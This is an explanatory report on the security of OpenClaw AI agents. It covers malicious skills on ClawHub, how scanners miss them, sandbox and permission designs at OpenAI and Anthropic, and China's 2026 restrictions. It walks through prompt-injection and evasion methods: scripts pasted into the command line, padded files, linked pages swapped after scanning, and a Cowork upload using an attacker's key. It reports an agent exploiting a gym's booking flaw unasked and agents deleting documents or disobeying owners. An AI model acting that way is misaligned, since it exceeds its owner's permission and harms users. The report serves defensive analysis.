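Snyk, a company that sells security software, found at least one security issue in 36.8% of 3,984 ClawHub skills but confirmed malicious instructions in only 76. The 76 is a minimum, because Snyk's researchers didn't have time to review every flagged skill by hand, according to their technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, mistakenly calls the 36.8% a "malicious-skill rate".

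In June, OpenClaw reported that ClawHub's own automated review had rated 206 of 67,453 skills malicious. The count covers skills that were public at the time, so it probably leaves out most of those that ClawHub had already removed.

| Source | Skills examined | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 on two other marketplaces | Malice, carelessness or a risky pattern | 26.1% |
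| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub | Any security issue | 36.8% |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 | Malicious instructions confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| OpenClaw | 67,453 on ClawHub | Malicious according to automated review | 206 (0.3%) |

Experts disagree about which skills are malicious. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), Yang, Ying and colleagues reviewed 157 skills from public marketplaces that another team had classed as malicious. They agreed that 95 were malicious, judged 34 harmless, and found the rest either risky without bad intent or impossible to classify.

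### Why a scanner can miss the harmful part

Antivirus programs look for files and code that resemble known malware, so they can miss a sentence that asks the owner to install a helper program. Many legitimate skills need to make the same request. Yang and colleagues found that scanners with fixed rules often missed ClawHavoc's instructions because the instructions contained no command that a rule could match.

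A language model can read a skill's instructions but still has to judge their purpose. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 treated a ClawHavoc skill's instruction to paste a script into the command line as an ordinary installation step. Another scanner often detected harmful instructions but dismissed them because the package contained no code to carry them out. However, an agent with command-line access can write the commands itself.

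Scanners also often flag harmless skills. One blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent a secret key to an outside server. The server belonged to the company that had issued the key, so this was an ordinary login.

An attacker can also put the harmful instructions on a linked page after the package has been scanned. The security firm AIR published a test skill that linked to genuine documentation, and the scanners approved it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR then replaced the linked page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. Moltbook's instruction file had the same weakness.

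A digital signature wouldn't have stopped AIR. Signing protects a skill's files against changes by outsiders, but the linked page isn't one of those files, and a malicious publisher can sign a malicious skill.

Attackers can also update the skill itself. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the security company Zenity Labs found copies of existing skills to which attackers later added password-stealing code. A valid signature wouldn't prevent this either if the same publisher made the update. For plugins, OpenClaw advises installing an exact version and inspecting the code. This would help with skills too, though few owners are likely to read the code.

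### What ClawHub has added

ClawHub first responded by letting users report skills, a change Secure Blink dates to February 2 or 3. Later that month, it began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that compares files with known malware. VirusTotal also uses a language model to summarize what the skill's code and instructions do. ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day, which can catch a harmful change to the package but may miss one on a linked page.

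OpenClaw said at the time that virus scanning was "not a silver bullet", because it wouldn't recognize harmful instructions in ordinary language. It then added ClawScan, an AI agent that looks for such instructions.

On June 1, OpenClaw announced that it was working with the chip company NVIDIA. ClawHub now checks each new version of a skill against its fixed rules and scans it with VirusTotal and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which also looks for hidden instructions and for code that doesn't match the skill's description. ClawScan weighs these results and the publisher's history, then gives a verdict before ClawHub lists the skill. Each skill also has a Skill Card with its origin, abilities and scan results. ClawHub checks this information itself, so an owner doesn't have to trust the publisher's description.

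The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.8% and the fixed rules 6.6%, but all three flagged only 0.7%. OpenClaw attributes this to each scanner checking for something different. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. ClawScan's ratings took both scanners' results as input, so these counts don't establish that VirusTotal is the better scanner.

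ClawScan rated another 25,504 skills suspicious, or 38% of the total. These skills remain available with a warning, which may have a minor cause. For example, ClawScan flagged *nvidia-nemoclaw* partly because it needs an NVIDIA key but doesn't declare it. Owners will probably start to ignore warnings that appear on more than a third of all skills.

### How much the scanners catch

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, searched ClawHub between February and May and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One used the same trick as ClawHavoc to install a password stealer on Macs, and ClawHub had marked it as passed. Another hid its malicious command in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had described this skill publicly in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

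Two of the five contained no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser. Each time the agent used it, it fetched a list of products from the publisher's site and told the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet so the publisher could buy a new token before everyone else. To catch either one, a scanner would have to recognize a dishonest business, which is harder than recognizing malware that steals data.

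Unit 42 looked for malicious skills that screening had missed, so its five cases don't give an error rate. They also predate the work with NVIDIA. The November study by Yang and colleagues measures error rates on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. It covers three scanners that ClawHub uses, including AI-Infra-Guard from the Chinese company Tencent. The ranges in the table come from running the same scanner with three language models.

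| Scanner | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector, fixed rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 68.7% to 94.2% | 7.0% to 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 79.8% to 87.5% | 7.3% to 13.6% |
| skill-vetter (not used by ClawHub) | 92.4% to 94.6% | 6.3% to 30.8% |

The 7.4% includes only skills that ClawHub's rules would block, not those they would mark as suspicious. Researchers had built 643 of the malicious skills for earlier tests, and the scanners generally did worse on skills from real marketplaces. Yang and colleagues didn't test ClawScan's final verdict, so the study doesn't show how many malicious skills ClawHub catches overall.

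Scanners with a language model catch most malicious skills, but when malicious skills are rare, most of the skills they block can be harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious. At its highest detection rate, SkillSpector would block 94 of them, along with about 2,200 harmless ones, so only 4% of the blocked skills would be malicious. This may be why ClawHub treats SkillSpector's findings as advice and relies on ClawScan for the verdict.

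Repeated scans can also give different results. When Yang and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard three times on one set of skills from real marketplaces, its verdict changed for 64% of them. If a marketplace relied on that scanner alone, an attacker could resubmit a rejected skill until it passed.

Better instructions for the scanners' language models may help a good deal. Scanners with a language model had found the harmful part in 64% to 90% of the malicious skills they missed, but rated it too low or dismissed it. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address such mistakes. In one test with GPT-5.4, misses fell from about 11 to 6 of 150 malicious skills, and false alarms fell from 66 to 9 of 150 harmless ones.

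Hossain and colleagues recommend running suspicious skills in a sandbox and recording what they do. They found that scanners that only read the text or look for known signatures missed up to 89% of malicious skills. A test run can show that a skill sends out passwords, but it wouldn't have caught AIR's skill while the linked page was still genuine. Hossain and colleagues' system also tests only the skills that earlier checks have flagged.

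The problem extends beyond ClawHub. In November, Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reported on a campaign that had run since July. One of the campaign's fake skills had passed three security scans and was still available on the marketplace skills.sh.

### Open publishing or review first

The best argument for an open marketplace is that people can share a skill for an unusual task without waiting for anyone's permission. Openness also helps with security. Koi, Snyk and Unit 42 could examine ClawHub's skills because the files are public, and OpenClaw has published its scan results so others can improve the scanners.

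Human review would also be expensive. ClawHub processes thousands of new skills and updates a day, and the experts who labeled skills for Liu and colleagues needed 15 to 30 minutes for each. At 2,000 submissions a day and 15 minutes each, review would take 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people. Reviewers would also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite research that found 4,410 Chrome extensions that stole search queries, although browser extensions are vetted more than skills are.

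The argument for reviewing skills before they are published is that a password stealer does its damage within minutes, while outsiders may take days or months to find it. According to Secure Blink, attackers began uploading malicious skills on January 27, and Koi completed its audit on February 1 or 2. ClawHub gave no warning to anyone who followed the skills' instructions between those dates. AgentWorm also spread most reliably between agents through skills, so approving one malicious skill can affect people who never visited the marketplace.

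Since June, ClawHub has used software to screen skills before publication. It could add human review only for skills that need the command line, prompt the owner to install something else, or fetch instructions from a site the publisher controls. These skills carry much of the risk, but there may still be too many for a small team to review.

Liu and colleagues also recommend limiting what each skill can do, much as a phone limits an app. If a weather skill could contact only its weather service, it couldn't send the owner's keys to anyone else, even if a scanner missed the theft. OpenClaw would have to run each skill's code separately to enforce this. Such limits wouldn't protect an owner who pastes a stranger's script into the command line, because the script runs outside the agent.

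## Running OpenClaw with less access: project settings and company deployments

An attacker who misleads an agent can use only the access that the agent has. Owners can reduce this access through OpenClaw's settings, and companies that run such agents for their staff have added further limits. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls such agents insecure by default because a single loop combines untrusted text, independent action, add-ons and privileged access to the machine. The paper treats this as a general software engineering problem that other agents share.

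### The project's own settings

An owner can limit an OpenClaw agent in five main ways.

| Setting | What it blocks | What it leaves open | In version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Commands and file changes outside the enclosure | Everything inside it, and every site it may contact | Off by default |
| List of allowed commands | Commands that aren't on the list | The separate file tools, and allowed commands that can start others | Off by default |
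| Approval prompts | Commands the owner rejects | Commands the owner approves without reading | Off by default |
| File limit | File tools opening anything outside the workspace | Commands, and the rule files inside the workspace | Available, but of little use without the sandbox |
| Protected secrets | Passwords and keys entering the chat or the model's context | The copy stored on the disk | Built in |

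The sandbox is the strongest of these because it works regardless of the model's output. It stopped AgentWorm in every trial. According to Auth0, a company that makes login software, turning the sandbox on takes a couple of lines in OpenClaw's configuration. But an attacker who takes over the gateway can switch it off, as attackers could with the malicious link of January 2026.

A sandbox also can't control how the agent uses the access it is given. TechSpot describes an Australian man who asked his OpenClaw agent to book a morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and, without being told to, used it to jump the queue. It may have needed only a connection to the booking site, which a sandbox would have had to allow for the task.

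The many advisories about OpenClaw's command rules showed that a list of allowed commands is weaker than it sounds. The developers have to anticipate every way of writing a dangerous command. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* recommends replacing the general command line with narrow, pre-approved commands that run in a short-lived environment. A command that only sends a summary to the owner, for example, can't delete a file however an attacker words the request.

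Approval prompts leave the decision to the owner. In version 2.0, a one-time approval for an automation expires if the automation's behavior changes. For example, if an owner approves a nightly job that copies photographs to a second disk, and a hostile message later gets the agent to change the job to upload them, the old approval should no longer count.

The file limit keeps the agent's file tools inside the workspace. It would not have stopped AgentWorm, because the rule file the worm changed is in the workspace. It also does not restrict commands.

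In version 2.0, when the agent asks for a password or key, OpenClaw hides the answer from the chat history and the model. The model can't repeat a password on a forum if it has never received it. Owners can also connect a broker for the password manager 1Password; otherwise, OpenClaw keeps the secrets in a store on the owner's disk.

### Version 2.0 and the audit

Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, describes the August release as a move from a personal agent toward software for teams. The release brought stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, more control over approvals, better handling of secrets, and auditing.

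The Register was much less impressed. According to ClawBeat's summary of its review, *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), OpenClaw doesn't encrypt stored secrets and leaves the sandbox off. The Register concluded that the release made OpenClaw easier to install but not secure by default.

The criticism of the sandbox seems more important than the one about encryption. Encrypting the store would help if someone copied the disk or a backup. It would help less against a misled agent, because OpenClaw has to decrypt a secret to use it, and without a sandbox the agent's commands run under the same user account as OpenClaw.

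Many people install OpenClaw to sort their files or operate programs they already have, and a sandbox gets in the way of both, which is a reason to leave it off by default. But if a sandboxed agent can't open the photo folder, the owner notices at once and can grant access to that folder, whereas an owner running without a sandbox may notice nothing until an attacker uses the extra access. Few owners seem to change this setting, so the default decides how most agents run.

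The Register also criticized the shared cloud sessions, in which several people work with the same agent. An administrator can let each person read along, make suggestions, write drafts or participate fully. These roles determine who may direct the agent, but the feature doesn't limit which files and network addresses the agent can reach. A full participant can therefore direct an agent that has access the participant lacks.

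OpenClaw's developers published a blog post on May 15, 2026 about where the project's security was heading, and another on September 16 about where to find security updates. Updates matter a great deal because each owner has to maintain the program. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, advises owners to make a backup before upgrading to 2.0, because the release moves their sessions into a database. TechSpot adds that this makes it difficult to return to an older version.

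The best outside evidence on version 2.0 is an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the audit confirmed 24 flaws: two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. Trail of Bits searched for flaws with AI tools, and its experts reviewed the results. OpenClaw fixed every flaw that needed action, both in 2.0 and in a long-term version, 2026.7.33, so owners who weren't ready for the new database could still get the fixes.

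Several of the flaws came from checking permissions at the wrong moment. In some cases, the software checked one file or action and then used another. In others, a permission limit did not carry over from one step of a request to the next. Trail of Bits also pointed out that if an owner withdraws a permission during a long task, the software has to check again before the next step, or the agent keeps the old access until it finishes, possibly many hours later.

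The audit found no critical flaws, which is encouraging because the advisories filed by April had included seven in the gateway alone. But a single audit can't find everything, and it isn't directly comparable with months of reports from many researchers. It was also part of an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet, and OpenAI has an interest in the result. According to OpenClaw, OpenAI also pays for some of the project's use of AI models and has given it a tool for finding and fixing flaws. An audit of this kind mostly finds checks that don't work as intended, so the 24 flaws it found would not include a sandbox that is off by design.

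### How OpenAI runs such agents

OpenAI runs OpenClaw agents with full access to its code. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, quotes RJ Marsan of OpenAI on an internal agent called Androidclaw. If an alert reports that the latest version of a program no longer builds, Androidclaw finds the change responsible, can quickly fix it, and can merge its own repairs into the shared code. Androidclaw needs access to the code to do this, so OpenAI has to control how the agent uses that access.

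In November 2026, OpenAI described a combination of five protections for agents that run continuously:

- Trusted services outside the agent manage it. On a home computer, the gateway does much of this work. If the services run where the agent's commands can't reach them, a misled agent can't loosen its own restrictions.
- The sandbox is the one from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.
- Automatic review has a model judge actions so that a person doesn't have to approve each one.
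- Each agent has an identity of its own. If it used an employee's login, the company couldn't tell the two apart in its records or block the agent without also blocking the employee.
- Logs let staff reconstruct what an agent did.

According to Bolin (2026), in *Codex サンドボックスの内部* ("Inside the Codex sandbox"), OpenAI built the sandbox because running commands on the user's computer is risky and is one of the things Codex does most often. The sandbox lets Codex work with the programs and files already there, within limits the user sets on files and network access. It works on macOS, Linux and Windows. OpenAI regards training the model as the foundation of its defenses and the sandbox as an additional layer, whereas OpenClaw's developers put the sandbox ahead of the model, which they rely on last.

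The five protections cover different failures. The sandbox limits the damage a bad command can do, but it can't block changes to shared code because Androidclaw has to be able to make them. Automatic review might catch a harmful change, though the reviewer is also a model and may make the same mistake as the agent. The logs help only after something has gone wrong.

Giving an agent its own identity solves part of the confused deputy problem. The company can see which agent acted and what it was allowed to do, but not whose text led to the action. If Androidclaw followed instructions in a hostile comment in a bug report, the records would name Androidclaw but not the comment's author.

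Individual owners can also give OpenClaw a separate identity. 1Password describes a customer who first installed OpenClaw on a main laptop and was alarmed by how much it could access. The customer then moved it to its own Mac Mini and gave it an email address and a 1Password account, as if it were a new employee. If something goes wrong, the customer can cancel those accounts and keep their own.

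### OpenClaw Enterprise

According to Lin, most organizations' IT departments ban programs like OpenClaw. OpenClaw Enterprise, announced on September 29, is meant to change this. OpenAI began the project and gave it to the OpenClaw Foundation, which has developed it further with NVIDIA and the software company Red Hat. It is free, and companies run it on their own servers.

OpenClaw Enterprise's protections resemble OpenAI's: boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, sandboxes, review by a language model, and detailed permissions. A company can replace the model, the sandbox or the program that runs the agent. This avoids dependence on one supplier, but means that two companies using OpenClaw Enterprise may have very different security.

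ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Is Going Enterprise (RFC 27) + Redis Agent File System* (2026) summarizes the design proposal. Each team or customer would get its own gateway, so an attacker who takes over one gateway wouldn't automatically control another team's agents. An agent would run under a different identity from the person who deployed it, and passwords would stay in the company's existing system for secrets. Nobody could alter a version of an agent once the company had deployed it, so any change would require a new version.

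This last rule could make an attack like AgentWorm harder if the agent's operating rules are part of the fixed version. But agents also need to keep their work. In a prototype described in the same summary, the user's workspace survives when the server that ran the agent is released and reused, so a false memory stored in that workspace would survive too.

In September, Lin considered the software ready for internal pilots, with version 1.0 due later in the year. OpenAI and Red Hat were running pilots, but they also helped develop it. Marsan praised Androidclaw for its usefulness rather than its security. Nobody seems to have published an independent security test of OpenClaw Enterprise.

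### Approval prompts at Anthropic

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, gives more detail about what went wrong with its own agents. It covers the chatbot site claude.ai, the programming agent Claude Code, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Willison (2026) praised the account and complained that developers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to judge how far to trust them.

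Claude Code's original default was nearly the opposite of OpenClaw's. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests users received, the less attention they paid to each one.

Most requests from a programming agent are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them. The 93% approval rate therefore doesn't by itself show that people were careless, and it doesn't measure how often they approve harmful requests, which matters more. In Anthropic's data, experienced users let the agent proceed without asking roughly twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted it more often while it was working. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. That doesn't work for an OpenClaw agent that starts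 running at three in the morning with no one watching.

Anthropic responded with a sandbox. Inside it, Claude Code can read files and change those in the current project, but it can't use the network without permission. Because most actions no longer needed approval, the number of prompts fell by 84%, and users might well read the ones that remain. Anthropic published the sandbox's code so that others could inspect it. Like OpenClaw's, this sandbox has to be switched on, but one setting enables it for every project, according to Anthropic's documentation.

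Anthropic also built an "auto mode", in which a second model decides whether a command may run. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of commands that go beyond the agent's task. This is a good result for everyday mistakes, but the figures don't cover commands that an attacker has written to fool the second model. Anthropic presents auto mode as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

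Automatic review can also create work for people. OpenClaw's developers closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

The model's own resistance has similar limits. In a test by the company Gray Swan, attackers fooled Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. An attacker on a forum can also try repeatedly, by posting as often as the site allows.

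Anthropic chose a stricter boundary for Cowork because most office workers can't judge whether a command is safe. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can open the folder the user selected but almost nothing else on the real computer. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, and each session gets a token with limited rights that can be canceled separately.

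Anthropic concludes that how strongly an agent is isolated should depend on how well the user can supervise it. OpenClaw's defaults instead give beginners and experts the same unrestricted command line.

### Where Anthropic's limits failed

Most of the failures involved an action that the system had permitted. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested whether an attacker could reach Claude Code through its user. The researcher emailed an employee instructions that looked like routine work, with a friendly request to run them. One step had Claude read the employee's cloud password file and send the contents to an outside server. The employee ran the instructions. When Anthropic repeated them 25 times, Claude sent out the data 24 times.

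Training the model to obey only its user doesn't help here, because the user gave the instructions. Owners of agents on Moltbook also gave the instructions themselves when they pasted a line from the site's home page into their chat. Blocking unknown network addresses would have stopped the theft, as would a sandbox without access to the password file.

Staff later shared the working instructions on the company's internal chat to discuss them, and a colleague pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. The researchers added a distinctive string to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

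Other flaws let Claude Code act before the user had agreed to anything. A project downloaded from the internet could include a settings file containing a command, which Claude Code ran at startup before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic received three reports of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. The fix was to read the settings only after the user had agreed.

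The most instructive failure concerned Cowork, whose virtual machine could contact only approved sites. Anthropic's own service had to be one of them, because Cowork can't work without it. An outside researcher reported the following attack:

1. The attacker gets a file into the folder that Cowork may read. It contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude follows the instructions, reads other files in the folder, and uploads them to Anthropic with the attacker's key.
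3. The software that checks network traffic sees an approved address and lets the upload pass.
4. The attacker finds the files in their own account.

The virtual machine worked as designed throughout. Approving a site also approves everything anyone can do there, but Anthropic had thought of its list of approved sites as a set of safe destinations. The repaired software accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, so an upload with the attacker's key fails.

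Another security finding about Cowork's sandbox followed in July 2026.

Anthropic notes that in these cases the established components, such as the virtual machine software, held up, while the parts its own engineers had written failed. Isolating Claude in a virtual machine also had a disadvantage for customers, because their security software couldn't see what happened inside it. Administrators can export logs afterward, but they can't use them to watch an attack as it happens.

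### One agent under three designs

Suppose an owner wants an agent to read a forum every morning and email them a summary. The agent only needs to read one site and send text to one address. The first table compares the access it would have under three designs. In the second design, the owner has turned on the sandbox and allowed the agent to contact only the forum and the mail service. In the third, two small programs outside the agent hold the tokens. One fetches new posts, and the other sends text only to the owner's address.

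| | Default installation | Sandbox | Tokens outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | All of the owner's files | A temporary copy of the workspace | None |
| Commands | Any | Any, inside the sandbox | None |
| Network | Any address | The forum and the mail service | None of its own |
| Tokens within reach | Forum token, mail login, other keys on the disk | Forum token and mail login | None |
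| Email | Read everything, write to anyone | Read everything, write to anyone | Write to the owner |

An attacker now publishes a post with hidden instructions, and the model follows them. The second table shows which attacks could succeed.

| Attack | Default installation | Sandbox | Tokens outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal passwords saved on the disk | Yes | No | No |
| Steal the forum token or mail login | Yes | Yes | No |
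| Send the owner's private email to the attacker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change the agent's rules for later sessions | Yes | Only if the sandbox can write to the real workspace | No |
| Put false information in the summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sandbox protects the computer well but not the accounts. The agent's commands need the forum token and the mail login, so both have to be inside the sandbox. The agent can send them out through the two approved sites, by posting them on the forum or emailing them to the attacker. Cowork's list has the same weakness.

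In the third design, the agent asks an outside program to act and never sees the token. This prevents theft of the token but not its misuse. If the mail program accepted any recipient, a misled agent could still write to the owner's entire address book. The protection therefore depends on limiting what the outside programs can do. The one that reads the forum should not be able to post, and the one that sends mail should not let the agent choose the recipient.

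The two programs must also run where the agent can't change them, and they should be short and simple, given Anthropic's experience with its own code. The owner should also keep OpenClaw updated, because a web page could break into the gateway even if the agent never reads a post.

All three designs let false information through because the agent writes the summary. An attacker could make the agent report that the owner's forum account is about to close and include a link to a fake login page. The owner may trust this more than ordinary spam because it comes from their own agent. The mail program could stop this trick by removing every link that doesn't lead to the forum, but that wouldn't prevent the summary from leaving out an important post. The owner can catch an omission only by reading some of the original posts.

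### What less access costs

The restricted agent can't answer a post, open a linked article, forward the summary to a colleague, or remember which subjects bored the owner last week. The owner could add these abilities, but someone would have to write another small program, with its own limits, for each one. People install a general agent largely to avoid planning each task in advance. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these systems more fun and interesting but also more dangerous.

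Few measurements exist of how much usefulness an agent loses when its access is limited. Safer programs often completed fewer ordinary tasks in the AutoRedClaw tests, but the programs differed in many other ways. Anthropic's experience with Cowork suggests that some of the loss comes from poor engineering rather than the limits themselves. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was useless if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that communicates with the model outside the machine and kept running commands inside it. Claude could then help the user fix the startup problem, and Anthropic says the change had minimal effect on security.

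Approval prompts could restore some of the lost abilities if the prompts are rare enough for people to read. For example, the agent could draft a reply to a forum post, and the outside program would publish it only after the owner had approved the exact text. An owner could review two or three such drafts a day, but could not keep up with a prompt for every command.

An owner who also wants a capable assistant can run two agents, a restricted one that reads the forum and another that has access to private files and email but never reads the forum. Anthropic warns that text from one agent may look more trustworthy to another than text from the web, even if it originally came from the web. In this example, the morning summary goes to the owner's inbox, which the second agent reads. An instruction hidden in a forum post could therefore reach the second agent through the summary, so the owner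 would have to keep the summaries out of its reach or send them to a separate address.

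## Who can see or stop agents spread over private machines

A sandbox protects only the agents whose owners turn it on. In March 2026, Chinese authorities tried to restrict OpenClaw on many machines at once. They could give orders to state organizations, but they could mostly only advise private owners.

### China's restrictions in March 2026

By March 11, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, relies on people who asked to remain anonymous because the notices were private. The terms varied:

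- Several organizations had to tell their superiors about existing installations, for security checks and possible removal.
- Certain employees, including some at state-run banks, could not install OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network.
- Other organizations could still use it with prior approval.

One person said the ban also covered the families of military personnel, which would be the only part that applied to private homes. Bloomberg doesn't say which authority issued each notice.

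The official reasons concerned security. On March 10, China's cyber emergency response team, CNCERT, called OpenClaw's default settings "extremely fragile". It said the agent's privileges are so extensive that an attacker who finds one way in can easily take over the whole system (China Daily, 2026). It also warned about publicly known flaws and hidden instructions in web pages. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* adds that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published guidelines and the central bank warned about AI in finance. Bloomberg suggests a political motive as well, since Beijing treats data as a matter of national security and worries about losing control of an important technology.

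CNCERT's concerns match what researchers had found. A March 13 warning from a center under the Ministry of Public Security was less accurate. It claimed that default settings let any internet address connect without a login (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*), but an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), an outside review of one company's scan results, explains that OpenClaw's container setup does listen on the network by default. Since late January, the gateway has required a token or password to start that way, but older versions may have been less strict.

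On March 22, CNCERT and an industry association published guidelines that also covered private users. They advise individuals to install OpenClaw only on a separate device, in a virtual machine or in an isolated container. They also advise against running it with administrator rights and recommend keeping sensitive personal data away from it. The advice is sensible, but private owners can ignore it.

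Meanwhile, local governments were promoting the software. On March 7, Shenzhen's Longgang district published ten draft measures to support people who build on OpenClaw. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) lists free help with deployment, three months of free computing power for one-person startups, and a 30% subsidy for using large models, up to 1 million yuan a year. Fortune (2026) describes grants of up to 10 million yuan, but the district's page calls this sum an equity investment. The city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for robotics and industrial advances that use OpenClaw. Shenzhen Government Online describes a "Government Lobster", an AI employee that runs inside the government's external network and uses its existing cloud security.

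An agency can run an agent its own technicians set up and still forbid employees to install one themselves, so these policies conflict less than they seem to. Longgang's free deployment service is harder to reconcile with the warning CNCERT issued three days later. The district could have gained some influence over private installations by making a sandbox or a separate machine a condition of its help, but its summary of the ten measures mentions no such condition.

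An order works better in an organization because the organization owns the computers, can search them, and can discipline employees who disobey. Private owners don't have to register their agents, so no authority has a list of them, and checking compliance would mean inspecting home computers. Even for the state organizations, nobody seems to have published how many installations they removed because of the notices.

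### What each party can observe and stop

The state is one of seven parties that could act against a misbehaving or hijacked agent.

| Party | What it can observe | What it can stop | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Transcripts, files and settings on the machine | The agent itself, by switching it off | Harm that happens unseen, and malware that runs separately |
| Employer | Company computers and the company network | Installation on company devices | Agents on employees' own machines and connections |
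| Software project | Update checks and usage statistics, unless the owner turns them off | Known flaws, in new versions | Old versions and modified copies |
| Model provider | The text the agent sends to the model, and the replies | Use of its own models | Agents that use another model |
| Agent network | Posts, messages and requests on its site | Accounts and posts on its site | Everything the agent does elsewhere |
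| Skill marketplace | The skills it lists and their downloads | New downloads | Installed copies and skills from other sites |
| State | Gateways open to the internet, and whatever companies must report | Use in organizations, and services within its territory | Most agents behind a home router |

The owner is best placed to see what an agent is doing and stop it, but has to notice the problem first. Some harm is easy to notice. One owner reported that an agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage, according to The Star. In China, self-described "lobster victims" reported agents that deleted documents or disobeyed orders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Quiet theft is harder to notice, and sometimes even a careful search of the records won't explain it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that when a skill downloads and runs code from elsewhere,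 that code runs outside any protected record, so an investigator can't trace its actions back to the skill.

Employers can ban an agent for any reason. Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude Code from July 10, 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Such a ban is easiest to enforce on computers the company manages. It doesn't stop an employee from forwarding work email to an agent at home, or a supplier's staff from trying out agents. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the company's head of threat intelligence, Jeremy Turner, advises organizations to ask their suppliers about their use of agents and to treat each agent like a new hire with access to everything on its machine.

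A model provider is unusually well placed to detect an attack on many owners, because it receives the web page or post that misled the model. If one hostile post reached thousands of agents, the provider would receive the same text from thousands of accounts. It could then refuse those requests or warn the owners. But to find the pattern, it would have to search its customers' private conversations, which many people would object to even if the search were automatic.

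Cutting off an account is simpler, but customers can get around it. Anthropic doesn't allow Chinese companies to use Claude. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, writes that Anthropic stepped up detection in July after reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance were still using Claude. They allegedly went through overseas subsidiaries, Microsoft's cloud service, and connections that hid their location, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. This case involved a rule about who may be a customer, not hijacked agents, but it shows that a provider has trouble excluding determined users. An ordinary owner who was cut off could switch to another company's model, because OpenClaw works with several.

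Moltbook is the clearest example of one party stopping many agents at once. When it reset every token in February, all its agents lost access to the site, whether or not their owners agreed. The reset changed nothing on the owners' machines, so an agent that had already saved a hostile instruction from a post kept both the instruction and its access to files and email.

Skill marketplaces have a similar limit. ClawHub can block a malicious skill within minutes of detecting it, but the files remain on every computer where it was installed. Detection is also unreliable. *After the Party* (2026) compared three snapshots of OpenClaw's skill registry from March to July 2026, during which the number of skills nearly doubled. Individual scanners detected between 22% and 61% of the problems identified in the researchers' own review, and a majority vote of the scanners wasn't a reliable substitute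 for review either. Users' comments didn't make up for the missed problems, because few skills had any comments.

The state can do more through companies than through individual owners. Many of the exposed gateways run on servers that customers rent from Tencent, Alibaba or Baidu. The customers control these installations, but the companies supply the servers and often the installation package. If those packages came with a sandbox and a closed gateway, many owners would be safer without doing anything. Under the March guidelines, cloud providers should assess the security of their servers and build in safeguards. This is probably the most useful part of the guidelines, though it too is only a recommendation.

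### Models at home and modified copies

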